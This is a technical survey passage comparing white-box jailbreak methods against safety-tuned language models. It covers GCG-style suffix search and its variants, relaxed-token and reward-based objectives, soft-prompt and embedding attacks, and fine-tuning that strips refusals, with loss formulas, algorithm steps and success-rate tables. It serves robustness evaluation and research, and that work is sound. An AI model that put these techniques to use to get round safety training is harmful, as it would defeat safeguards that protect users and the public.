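# Comparing white-box attack methods against aligned language models

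## What white-box attacks change and how their success is measured

A white-box attack on a language model uses the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), its gradients or its internal activations, and not only the text it returns. The usual target is a safety-tuned chat model, also called an aligned model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. The attacker wants it to comply with a request that it would normally refuse. The dozens of methods that researchers have published since 2023 differ considerably in what they change. Some search for odd strings of text to append to a request. Others feed the model input vectors that no text could produce, or retrain it.

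The term "white-box" comes from computer security, where it has a stricter meaning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves it for an attacker with full knowledge of a system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data. By that standard, most attacks on downloaded models are gray-box, since few developers release their training data. In papers on language models, "white-box" usually covers any attacker who has the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit queries and read the answers.

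### From a typed request to a reply

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model to refuse cooking questions such as "How do I boil an egg?"

Before the model receives a user's question, software wraps it in a chat template, which adds a system message with standing instructions and markers that open the user's and assistant's turns. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a setting in which the user controls only the words of the request, but someone running the model on their own machine also controls the template.

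Next, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Discrete prompt optimisation works at this stage, leaving the question unchanged and using the model's gradients to guide a search for real tokens to add, usually as an adversarial suffix at the end. The best-known algorithm, GCG, swaps one token at a time. The search is hard because there are no intermediate values between tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ different suffixes of length twenty. But the result is text, so the attacker can type it into a chat window.

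The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding vector, a list of numbers. Among the models in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), the list has 2,048 entries at 1–2 billion parameters, 4,096 at 7–8 billion and 5,120 at 12–15 billion. In ordinary use, the model receives only vectors from the table, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. An embedding-space attack can also use vectors that are not in the table. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) appends vectors to the embedded request, keeps the model's weights frozen, and adjusts all the added vectors together by following the gradient, with no limit on how far they may move. If the attacker trains one set of vectors and reuses it across many requests, the set is called a soft prompt.

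The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new activations from the previous layer's. A latent-space attack alters these activations partway through, for example by adding a vector to them or removing one direction from them. (Classifications vary a little at this point. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, file embedding-space attacks under latent-space ones, and count both, along with changes to the weights, as tampering.)

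A fine-tuning attack trains the model further to change its weights, which each layer uses in its arithmetic. It may update all of them, or use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The attacker then doesn't need to add anything to the request. The model answers the plain question about eggs and the questions that follow it.

The last layer assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply ends.

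### What safety tuning changes, and the loss that attacks minimise

After its first round of training, a model continues text of any kind. Developers then train it further on safety data, typically with human or AI feedback on its answers. This often gives the model what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) calls refusal mechanisms, which identify a request as harmful and decline it. On the path above, the visible effect is a shift in the first few next-token probabilities, with "Sorry" becoming more likely and "Sure" less likely.

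The tuning does not necessarily remove capabilities the model already had. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while performance held up on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. An attacker in that position only needs to get the model to start answering, because the model already has the capability.

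Many attacks therefore aim at the opening of the reply. They minimise what *Claudini* (2026) terms the token-forcing loss, the negative log-probability of a chosen opening $t_1, \dots, t_T$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\,(t_i \mid c(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the part the attacker controls, and $c(x)$ is everything the model receives before its reply: the system message, template, request and $x$ itself. Each term measures how unlikely the next target token is, given the earlier ones.

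Suppose the target for the egg question is three tokens, "Sure", a comma and "here", and the refusing model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.80 (all invented). With natural logarithms, the loss is 3.91 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 4.24, and the probability of the whole opening is 0.0144, about 1 in 70. If an attack raises the three probabilities to 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90, the loss drops to 0.51 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.67, and the probability of the opening rises to about one half. Nearly all of the original loss came from the first token, because even the refusing model is likely to produce the other two once "Sure" is in place.

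Attackers lower the same sum by changing tokens, input vectors or activations, depending on the kind of attack. Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises a sum of the same form over complete example answers by changing the weights.

The loss only approximates what the attacker wants, and the choice of target matters. Zou and colleagues decided against forcing a complete answer, because a question has many acceptable answers and a fixed one would not carry over to other requests. Forcing only the first token, such as "Sure", is too loose, because a suffix amounting to "never mind, tell me a joke" could also produce it. They settled on an opening that repeats the request in the affirmative, on the intuition that a model that starts this way will probably go on to comply. A reply can still open with "Sure, here" and turn into a refusal or nonsense, so researchers have to judge the full reply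 separately.

### One request or many, one model or another

In a per-request attack the attacker optimises for a single request and starts again for the next. A universal attack minimises the average loss over $N$ training requests,

$$\min_{a} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_j(a),$$

where $a$ is whatever the attacker alters, and then reuses the same $a$ on requests that played no part in the optimisation. Zou and colleagues, for instance, fitted one suffix to 25 requests and tried it on 100 others.

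A success with a universal attack is easier to interpret than a success with an attack fitted to one question. Che and colleagues used only universal attacks in their experiments, because an attack fitted to one question can make the model give the right answer without drawing on anything it has learned. An optimiser with enough freedom could in effect write "ten minutes" into the input for the egg question, but this method fails on a hundred questions from outside the training set.

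The other distinction is where the attacker builds the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack direct if the attacker builds it on the target system, and a transfer attack if the attacker builds it on a different one. White-box methods can reach closed models through transfer. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and then sent them as ordinary text to commercial chatbots, with success that varied widely between chatbots. Vectors are harder to transfer. Those chatbots would not have accepted them as input, and even among open models, a vector of 4,096 numbers does not fit a model that takes 5,120, so the soft-prompt tests in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* stay within groups of models of equal width.

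### Success, damage and the attacker's means

The standard result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(r_i, q_i)$$

$J$ is the judge, which returns 1 if reply $r_i$ counts as a success on request $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. Thirty successes in 200 requests give an ASR of 15%. The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a second language model with written instructions, or a person, and this choice can change the ASR. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) got 1.9% from one judge and 7.7% from another on the same replies. Some studies use a graded measure instead. The StrongREJECT score, which Che and colleagues use for their jailbreaking tests, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far a reply complies and how specific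 and convincing it is.

ASR does not measure damage to the model. Retraining that removes refusals can also ruin the model's competence, and a phrase-matching judge would still record success, because gibberish contains none of the refusal phrases it looks for, such as apologies. Evaluations therefore also need to measure utility, which is how well the model still performs ordinary tasks. Che and colleagues combine two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and AGIEval, with MT-Bench, which uses long answers. They give MT-Bench half the weight because it is the only one of the three that captures fluency. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report an ASR but only three report utility.

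An ASR also means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. Wallace and colleagues assume a skilled team with strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Schwinn and colleagues consider someone with an open model on consumer hardware. A 90% success rate would perhaps be unsurprising for the first attacker but alarming for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only once a study has fixed its criterion of success, the population of requests and the conditions of the attack. Their analysis covers only prompting attacks, and they note that attacks using the weights need a different setup.

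### Why researchers run these attacks

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, are exposed to all white-box attacks from the day of release. The user can switch off any external filter and intervene at any stage of the model's computation, and the developer cannot recall the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o proved excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month.

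Sending harmful questions to the released version of an open-weight model does not test the modified version that a determined attacker would use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that a rigorous assessment should cover feasible modifications, including fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same position on worst-case assessment. So do Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, who add that one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people who could not have removed them themselves. However, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

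The second reason also applies to closed models, because their developers have white-box access to them. Testing with prompts reveals only the failures that those prompts trigger, so the worst behaviour found is a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. Che and colleagues propose testing models under attacks that go beyond what a prompt can do, an idea they borrow from structural engineering, where buildings have to withstand loads well above those expected.

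Every string of real tokens is also a list of embedding vectors, and so a possible soft prompt. The best possible soft prompt of a given length must therefore reach a loss at least as low as the best possible suffix of that length, though an actual optimiser may not find it. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses soft prompts as a deliberately excessive test of methods that steer a model's output towards a concept. Two methods that had kept 73–85% of their effect under black-box attacks kept only 33–42% under soft prompts.

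This containment does not hold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can overstate the danger from prompts, because it can teach a model things that no prompt would have brought out. It can also understate the danger if the tester trains the model badly. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour, which is too strong if taken literally, because a better attack may succeed where the tested one failed.

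The kinds of attack compare as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Access needed | Can the attacker send the result as text? | Does it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete prompt optimisation | Tokens in the prompt | Gradients for the search; a text box to use the result | Yes | No; the text must accompany each request |
| Embedding-space attack, per request | Input vectors | Gradients, and control of the model's input layer | No | No |
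| Soft prompt | Input vectors, reused across requests | Gradients, and control of the model's input layer | No | No; the attacker must load the saved vectors each time |
| Latent-space attack | Activations inside the network | Control of the computation between layers | No | No; the change must recur on every run |
| Fine-tuning attack | Weights, or added LoRA matrices | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | No | Yes, for all later requests and in every copy |

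## Searching for adversarial text token by token

Text is hard to attack with gradients because tokens are discrete. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but a token can only be swapped for a different token.

### Text attacks before GCG

The text attacks of early 2023 mostly failed against chat models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two of them: ARCA, which swaps one token at a time, and GBDA, which optimises mixtures of tokens. Each attack could alter up to thirty tokens of the user's message and had to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase. When these tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of attempts on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but in 8% on Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid such output. GBDA succeeded in 16% of attempts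 on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

The attacks' low success rate on Vicuna could mean that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on cases known to have solutions. They used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2 produce a token with a normal probability of about one in a million, then ran the attacks over the same search space. ARCA found a solution in only 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA reached only 30.6%. The low success rate on Vicuna was therefore not evidence of robustness.

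Carlini and colleagues had more success with images. They attacked four chat models that accept pictures, and every attempt produced the chosen toxic text. These models turn a picture into input vectors, which an attacker can adjust almost continuously by changing the pixels. The researchers conjectured that a better optimiser could do the same with text. Carlini and Nasr went on to co-author GCG, which appeared the following month.

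### How GCG chooses a swap

GCG (short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient) starts from a meaningless suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token per step. Of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, even those that differ from the current one in a single token number about 640,000 (20 positions times 32,000 tokens), and the attacker has to run the model to score each of them. GCG uses the gradient to decide which ones are worth scoring. In the original experiments, Zou and colleagues repeated these steps 500 times:

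1. Write each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's own place. The loss depends on these numbers through the embedding table, so one backward pass through the model gives a derivative for every token at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative derivatives. These are the swaps that should lower the loss most. Twenty positions give 5,120 of them.
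3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, and make 512 candidate suffixes that each differ from the current one in one token.
4. Run the model on every candidate, compute its exact loss, and keep the candidate with the lowest.

A full run therefore scores 256,000 suffixes, which is well under half the number of single-token changes available at the very first step.

The derivatives come from a straight-line approximation. If $e_i$ is the embedding vector of the current token, $e_v$ that of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $e_i$, then

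$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_i) + g^\top (e_v - e_i).$$

This is accurate when the two vectors are close together, but tokens are often far apart. Consider an invented model with embedding vectors of only two numbers, $(a, b)$, and the loss $0.5 + 0.25\,[(a-2)^2 + b^2]$. The suffix contains the word "now", at $(0, 0)$, so the loss is 1.5. The gradient there is $(-1, 0)$, which means that increasing $a$ should help and changing $b$ should make no difference. Two swaps are on the shortlist:

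| Replacement for "now" | Embedding | Loss predicted from the gradient | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kindly" | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| "teapot" | (1.2, 2) | 0.30 | 1.66 |

The gradient ranks "teapot" first, although this swap would actually raise the loss. The loss is flat in the $b$ direction at "now" but curves upwards further out, where "teapot" lies. GCG computes the exact loss for both words and keeps "kindly". But this check can't recover a good swap that the shortlist or the random draw has missed. GCG also accepts the best candidate in each batch even when it is worse than the current suffix.

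In real models, the gradient can rank token swaps very poorly. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of shortlisted swaps with their true ranking and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The test used a one-token suffix and covered only the 64 tokens the gradient ranked highest, so the gradient may still be reasonably good at separating those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary.

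AutoPrompt, an algorithm from 2020, uses the same gradient as GCG but picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there. GCG spreads the same number of trials over all positions. In Zou and colleagues' universal attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-tuned model that Meta released in 2023, this change raised the success rate on held-out requests from 35% to 84%. On Vicuna-7B, both methods reached 98%.

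Better algorithms may not explain the whole difference between the 98% and Carlini and colleagues' 8% on Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues' attacks had to produce a specified toxic phrase, while Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request. When Zou and colleagues also required Vicuna to produce exact harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%.

### Changes to the search

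Most of GCG's successors keep its loop and change how it picks swaps. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace errors like the one with "teapot" to the gradient score, which combines a swap's direction and length, so a long step in a mediocre direction can outscore a shorter step in the right one. Their attack, TAO, filters swaps by direction first and then considers length. In the toy case, "kindly" points exactly downhill (a cosine of 1), while "teapot" has a cosine of 0.51. Filtering by direction alone raised TAO's success rate from 55% to 65% in their ablation, a test that adds or removes one component at a time.

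Faster-GCG instead adds a penalty for distance. In the toy case, any penalty above about 0.15 per unit would put "kindly" first. On the real model, the penalty raised agreement with the true ranking from 0.044 to 0.285, which is much better but still low. Faster-GCG also draws highly ranked swaps more often than others, and it keeps a record of suffixes it has already scored, because GCG was rescoring old ones about 6% of the time. The record matters much more than one would expect from that 6%. Removing it lowered Faster-GCG's score on Llama-2 from 66.0% to 42.2%, well below plain GCG's 58.2%, probably because an algorithm that favours its top-ranked swaps keeps drawing the same ones.

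Other variants change several tokens per step. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced I-GCG, which merges the best single-token swaps from each step one after another and scores the merged suffixes too. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) criticises the extra scoring and uses the gradient to choose several positions to change together.

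I-GCG also begins from a suffix that has already worked on an easier request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, plain GCG succeeded on 54% of requests after an average of 510 iterations. Multi-token updates raised this to 72% in 418 iterations, and the inherited suffix raised it to 68% in 64 iterations. The full method, which also changes the target opening, reached 100% in 55 iterations. The average doesn't seem to include the work of finding the inherited suffix, though. When Xu and colleagues gave every request the same fixed starting suffix, I-GCG reached 68% on this model and TAO reached 92%.

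Some of the proposed improvements are small or don't replicate. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) blends each gradient with those of earlier steps, a standard technique in training neural networks. On Vicuna, this raised average success by 1.3% and cut the average number of steps from 12.62 to 12.46. But in *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), adding momentum to GCG on Llama-2 lowered success from 56% to 46% at 500 steps and made no difference at 1,000. In the same tests, multi-token updates lowered success by 2 points at 500 steps and raised it by 12 at 1,000. The value of each technique evidently depends on the model, the number of steps and the rest of the algorithm.

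### Mixtures of tokens

Relaxation methods make the tokens continuous during the search. Each position holds a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, with weights that add up to one, and the model receives the corresponding mixture of embedding vectors. The attacker can then follow the gradient at all positions at once, but has to turn the mixtures back into text at the end.

GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), treats the weights as a probability distribution over texts and minimises the expected loss. Ordinary random sampling would block the gradient, so GBDA uses a smooth substitute, the Gumbel-softmax. If $\Theta_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ at position $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is random noise, then the weight of that token is

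$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + \gamma_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + \gamma_{iv})/T\right)}.$$

At a low temperature $T$, one token gets nearly all the weight. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how the attacker then samples real texts from the finished distribution and can add terms to the loss to favour fluent text close to the original meaning. The method has many parameters, with 640,000 scores for a suffix of only 20 tokens.

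The method's weak point is converting the optimised mixture back to text. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains tokens at $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$. An equal mixture of the two sits at $(2, 0)$ and reaches the lowest possible loss, 0.5, but no text can produce that input. Either token by itself gives a loss of 1.5, which is no better than the original "now".

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) tries to prevent this during the search. After each gradient step, the attack moves the weights back to the nearest valid mixture, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. It then applies a second projection that limits how evenly the weight can be spread over tokens. The attack phases in this limit gradually, so the search can range widely at first but later has to settle near real tokens.

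The older relaxation methods did badly against safety-tuned models. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, GBDA succeeded on 0% of held-out requests and PEZ, another relaxation method, on 1%. On the task of producing exact harmful strings, their average losses were 5.0 and 4.5, against 0.3 for GCG. GCG probably did better here because it scores real suffixes at every step, so it has nothing to round at the end.

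### How much the gradient is worth

GCG's heavy reliance on the exact check raises the question of whether it needs the gradient at all. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this while developing GCG++, an improved version of GCG. GCG++ skips suffixes it has already visited, fills every batch completely, and uses a loss that stops rewarding increases in a target token's probability once that token is the model's most likely prediction. On Llama-2, it also puts a space before the target opening, because this model strongly tends to begin its replies with one.

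On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG reached a 56% success rate after 500 steps and GCG++ reached 80%. These figures count replies that reproduce the target opening word for word, whether or not a harmful answer follows. The space had the largest effect of any single change. Adding it to plain GCG raised success from 56% to 76% at 1,000 steps. On Vicuna, which has no such tendency, the same space could cut the success of GCG++ from 90% to 22%.

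This may also explain an odd result in the original GCG experiments. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it fitted a separate suffix to each, but on 88% of the 25 training requests when it fitted one suffix to all of them. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that satisfying many objectives at once shouldn't be easier than satisfying one. Since GCG++ did much better on single requests, the 56% rate was probably due more to the attack's setup than to the model's robustness.

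They then removed the gradient from GCG++ and drew swaps uniformly at random, still scoring each candidate exactly. After 1,000 steps, this version reached 78%, compared with 94% for the version with gradients. Original GCG, with gradients, stayed at 56%. So on this model, better engineering without the gradient added 22 points to GCG, and the gradient added another 16. The gradient's contribution may be closer to 10 points, because an ablation table in the same paper lists 88% for GCG++ at 1,000 steps. These sizes are rough because there were only 50 requests, so a 16-point gap is eight requests.

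The gradient seems to help mainly by filtering out weak candidates, which reduces the number of trials needed. A run of 1,000 steps with 512 candidates each scores about half a million suffixes, and with that many draws, random swaps often include a good one. Guidance should matter more on a tight budget, and some evidence supports this. When Sitawarin and colleagues allowed only 25,000 queries to Llama-2, their random search produced the target opening for 10% of requests, while PAL, which uses gradients from Vicuna as a stand-in, produced it for 38%. Human judges found harmful answers for 26% of requests with random search and 48% with PAL. Gradients don't explain the whole gap, because PAL also starts from a suffix built on Vicuna and uses Vicuna to discard weak candidates.

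An attack that searches without gradients can still need more access than a strictly black-box attack allows. The random version of GCG++, for example, needs the exact loss, which is computed from the model's probabilities for the target tokens. Chat windows don't show these probabilities, but some APIs reveal a few of them and let users bias the choice of tokens, which was enough for Sitawarin and colleagues to reconstruct the loss for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

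How an algorithm proposes candidates also matters. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines readable prompts. It scored 27.7% on Llama-2 in Li and colleagues' tests, compared with 58.2% for GCG.

### Rewarding harm instead of a fixed opening

All of these searches aim at a fixed opening. Sitawarin and colleagues write the attacker's real goal as a sum over every possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$:

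$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_y P(\text{harm} \mid y)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The token-forcing loss replaces this whole sum with one chosen opening, so it can miss many successful responses. Of 37 successful attacks on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, only 6 produced the target opening word for word. The others began differently, for instance by going straight into the requested text. The loss can also reward failures, as when a model agrees to give dangerous instructions and then supplies an ordinary food recipe.

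Jia and colleagues kept the fixed opening but extended it with a phrase in which the model calls its own output harmful. On Llama-2, this raised GCG's success from 54% to 82%, at the price of nearly doubling the average number of iterations. Xu and colleagues disagree with this approach, on the grounds that such an admission runs against the model's safety training and makes the target harder to reach. They penalise refusals that follow the opening instead:

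$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log p(t \mid x) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, t),$$

where $t$ is the target opening, $r$ a refusal collected from the model beforehand, and $\alpha$ a positive weight. Once the model produces the opening, a second loss penalises whatever harmless continuation it is currently giving. In their ablation, replacing the admission with the refusal penalty raised success from 65% to 100% and cut the average number of iterations from 620 to 261. The second loss only made the attack slightly faster.

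*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) drops the fixed opening as the measure of progress. It borrows an algorithm from reinforcement learning, REINFORCE, to maximise the expected reward $R(y)$ that a judge gives to the model's own replies:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\right].$$

The attacker samples several replies, has the judge score them, and changes the prompt to make the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, the model that refuses cooking questions might reply "Sure, here is why I can't discuss eggs" in one sample and "About ten minutes" in another. A loss that forces the opening "Sure, here" favours the first reply, while a judge that rewards actual answers would reward only the second.

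The new objective is an alternative to the token-forcing loss and can be used in existing gradient-based searches such as GCG. If the judge is well calibrated, the attack optimises the probability of a harmful answer directly. However, it will also exploit the judge's mistakes, since a reply wrongly scored as compliant earns the same reward as one that complies. The search can also stall at the start, because the estimated gradient is zero if every sampled reply is a refusal with a reward of zero. The attack therefore needs at least one partly compliant reply to make progress.

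### Results on newer models

In its 2026 revision, the Faster-GCG paper reran several of these attacks on five open-weight models released between July 2023 and February 2026. Every attack in the GCG family scored 64 candidates per step for 500 steps, an eighth as many in total as in GCG's original setup. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful behaviours.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Average |
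|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58.2% | 47.7% | 80.6% | 64.5% | 77.9% | 65.8% |
| I-GCG | 89.6% | 43.1% | 77.1% | 56.1% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| TAO | 68.9% | 50.1% | 83.6% | 56.6% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| Faster-GCG | 66.0% | 54.2% | 81.4% | 67.1% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| Faster-GCG++ | 71.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 68.6% | 88.7% | 78.1% |
| PAIR (black-box) | 42.9% | 65.3% | 96.8% | 85.0% | 47.0% | 67.4% |

Li and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they are averages of a graded score between 0 and 1 from two automated judges. 78.1% therefore doesn't mean that the attack broke 78 requests in 100. For the GCG family, they also count only the best score among ten suffixes for each request, which raises the figures.

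Three years of better search have gained less than the original papers suggest. On average, TAO beats GCG by one point and Faster-GCG beats it by four. I-GCG is far ahead on Llama-2, where Jia and colleagues ran their ablations and tuned its main setting, but falls behind plain GCG on all four newer models. Faster-GCG++ beats GCG by twelve points, but nearly nine of those come from changes to the task rather than the search. It uses 40 tokens instead of 20 and places them before the request instead of after it.

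The evidence that Faster-GCG saves computation is more convincing. On Llama-2, Faster-GCG with 64 candidates per step scored about the same as GCG with 512 (66.0% against 65.5%) and took 7 minutes per request instead of 49.

The black-box row is perhaps the most awkward for white-box search. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complies, and needs no gradients or probabilities. It beats every GCG variant in the table on Gemma-3 and Llama-3.1, by 12 points or more, and loses badly on Llama-2 and Qwen3.5. So access to the weights doesn't guarantee a stronger attack if the attacker uses it only to search for a short suffix. (The comparison isn't strict, because PAIR may write prompts of any length.)

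Attack scores fell sharply when Qwen3.5-4B was set to write out its reasoning before answering, from 77.9% to 30.5% for GCG and from 88.7% to 37.4% for Faster-GCG++. For this test, Li and colleagues changed the target so that the model would close its reasoning section and then begin an affirmative answer. A weaker attack objective could explain part of the drop, so the result doesn't show that reasoning models are safer against other attacks. All five models tested are also small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

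Simple defences also help, at least against an attacker who doesn't account for them. A filter that rejects improbable text cut Faster-GCG's score on Llama-2 from 66.0% to 26.1%, and reminding the model to act responsibly cut it to 10.6%. Li and colleagues expect that an attack designed with the defence in mind could recover some of the lost score.

### Transfer to closed models

The result that made GCG famous was the transfer of its suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, to commercial chatbots. Later papers have repeated the exercise with stronger attacks and newer targets:

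| Source | Attack and the model it was built on | Success on closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | GCG, several suffixes; Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-3.5 86.6%, PaLM-2 66.0%, GPT-4 46.9%, Claude 2 2.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | I-GCG; Vicuna | GPT-3.5 22%, GPT-4 4% |
| Xu and colleagues | TAO, one suffix; Vicuna | GPT-3.5 Turbo 82%, GPT-4 Turbo 8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 6%, Gemini 2 Flash 4% |
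| Li and colleagues | Faster-GCG; Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 21.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 5.6%, GPT-5 mini 0.6% |

The rows use different requests and judges, so the exact percentages aren't comparable. The 2023 figures are also inflated, because a request counts as broken if any one of several suffixes works. Zou and colleagues got 34.3% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4 with the better of two suffixes built on Vicuna alone. Even so, it is fairly clear that suffixes from small open models worked well on GPT-3.5 and have worked poorly on most closed models since.

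The 21.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception, but it is hard to interpret. It is again an average graded score, and Li and colleagues give no score for the same requests without a suffix. This baseline isn't always negligible, since GPT-4 complied in 2023 with 8.0% of the requests Zou and colleagues sent it unaltered. Plain GCG scored 16.0% on Sonnet 4, so the better search added at most 5.5 points.

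GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target for these suffixes. Zou and colleagues note that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, so a suffix fitted to Vicuna was in a sense fitted to an imitation of the target. They also found that more optimisation can hurt. In a 500-step run, success on the closed models rose over the first half, then declined as the suffix overfitted to quirks of the open models used to build it, where the loss kept falling slowly.

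If that is right, a more efficient optimiser alone won't restore the transfer rates of 2023. The attacker also needs an open model similar enough to the closed one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that finding one remains difficult.

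## Optimising the input vectors with soft prompts and embedding-space attacks

GCG is slow mainly because its result has to be text. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can instead pass vectors straight to the model's first layer. An embedding-space attack uses this access to adjust the vectors in small steps along the gradient, without scoring candidate token swaps or rounding the vectors to actual tokens.

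### From prompt tuning to an attack

The method began as an alternative to fine-tuning. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, wanted to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a retrained copy for each. They froze the weights of T5, a Google language model, put a few extra vectors in front of each embedded input, and trained only those vectors on labelled examples. They called the vectors a soft prompt and the method prompt tuning. For the largest T5, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion in a retrained copy.

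On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning on small models but matched it at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a single vector gave strong results, and the choice of initialisation no longer mattered.

An attacker only has to change the training target from labelled answers to an affirmative opening. Training the vectors then minimises the token-forcing loss. Lester and colleagues' results suggest that large models may be particularly easy to steer this way, although their experiments tested ordinary tasks, not refusals.

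### Reuse and constraint

Papers use the names of these attacks loosely. Schwinn and colleagues put "soft prompt" in their title, but in many of their experiments they fit new vectors to each request instead of reusing them. *Depth Charge* (2026) groups soft prompts with steering vectors, which change activations deeper in the network, and calls both "embedding-level" attacks. It is more useful to compare the attacks by whether the attacker reuses the vectors and how far the vectors may move.

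A soft prompt is a universal attack, while a per-request attack needs new vectors each time. In either case, the attacker may also limit the size of the change. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th input vector, a norm limit requires

$$\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance allowed. The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, where the limit keeps the altered picture looking like the original. In a language model, it keeps the vectors near those of real tokens. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit because they wanted the model's worst-case behaviour. Free vectors can do anything that limited ones can, but a success under a tight limit is more informative about the model, since it shows that refusals fail on inputs very close to ordinary ones.

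### One step of the attack

At each step, Schwinn and colleagues compute the loss on the target opening and update the appended vectors $e$:

$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_e \mathcal{L}(e^{t})\right).$$

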